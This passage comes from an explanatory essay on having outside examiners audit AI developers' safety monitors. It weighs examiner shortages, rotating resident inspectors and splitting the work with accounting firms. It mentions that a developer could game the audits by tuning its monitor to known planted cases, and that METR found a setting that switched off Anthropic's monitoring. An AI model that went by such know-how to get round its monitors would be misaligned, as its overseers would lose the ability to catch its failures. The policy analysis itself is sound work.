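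A developer could still game the requirement by tuning its monitor to last quarter's planted cases and neglecting everything else, as hospitals under a mandate may have worked toward the mandate instead of their own risks. Examiners would need fresh cases every quarter, a promise that the developer won't train on them, and time to investigate their own concerns. METR studied Anthropic's system and found the setting that switched off its monitoring, which no fixed list of tests would have included.

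For now, the shortage of examiners is the hardest objection to answer. If twelve developers each hosted six people, as Anthropic does, they would need 72 specialists, who are also the people who test new models before release. Homewood and colleagues note that AI evaluation organizations know the technology but have no experience of compliance reviews, while the large accounting firms have the opposite problem. Splitting the work would help, because accountants can draw samples and match logs, which is ordinary auditing, while the few AI experts write the planted cases and run the attacks.

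Governments could also start with one or two controls at the largest developers. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every power plant, which suggests that a small permanent presence can be sustained. Inspectors who stay for years may grow friendly with the staff they check, so their employers would have to rotate them. Rotation would require even more inspectors, who are already scarce.
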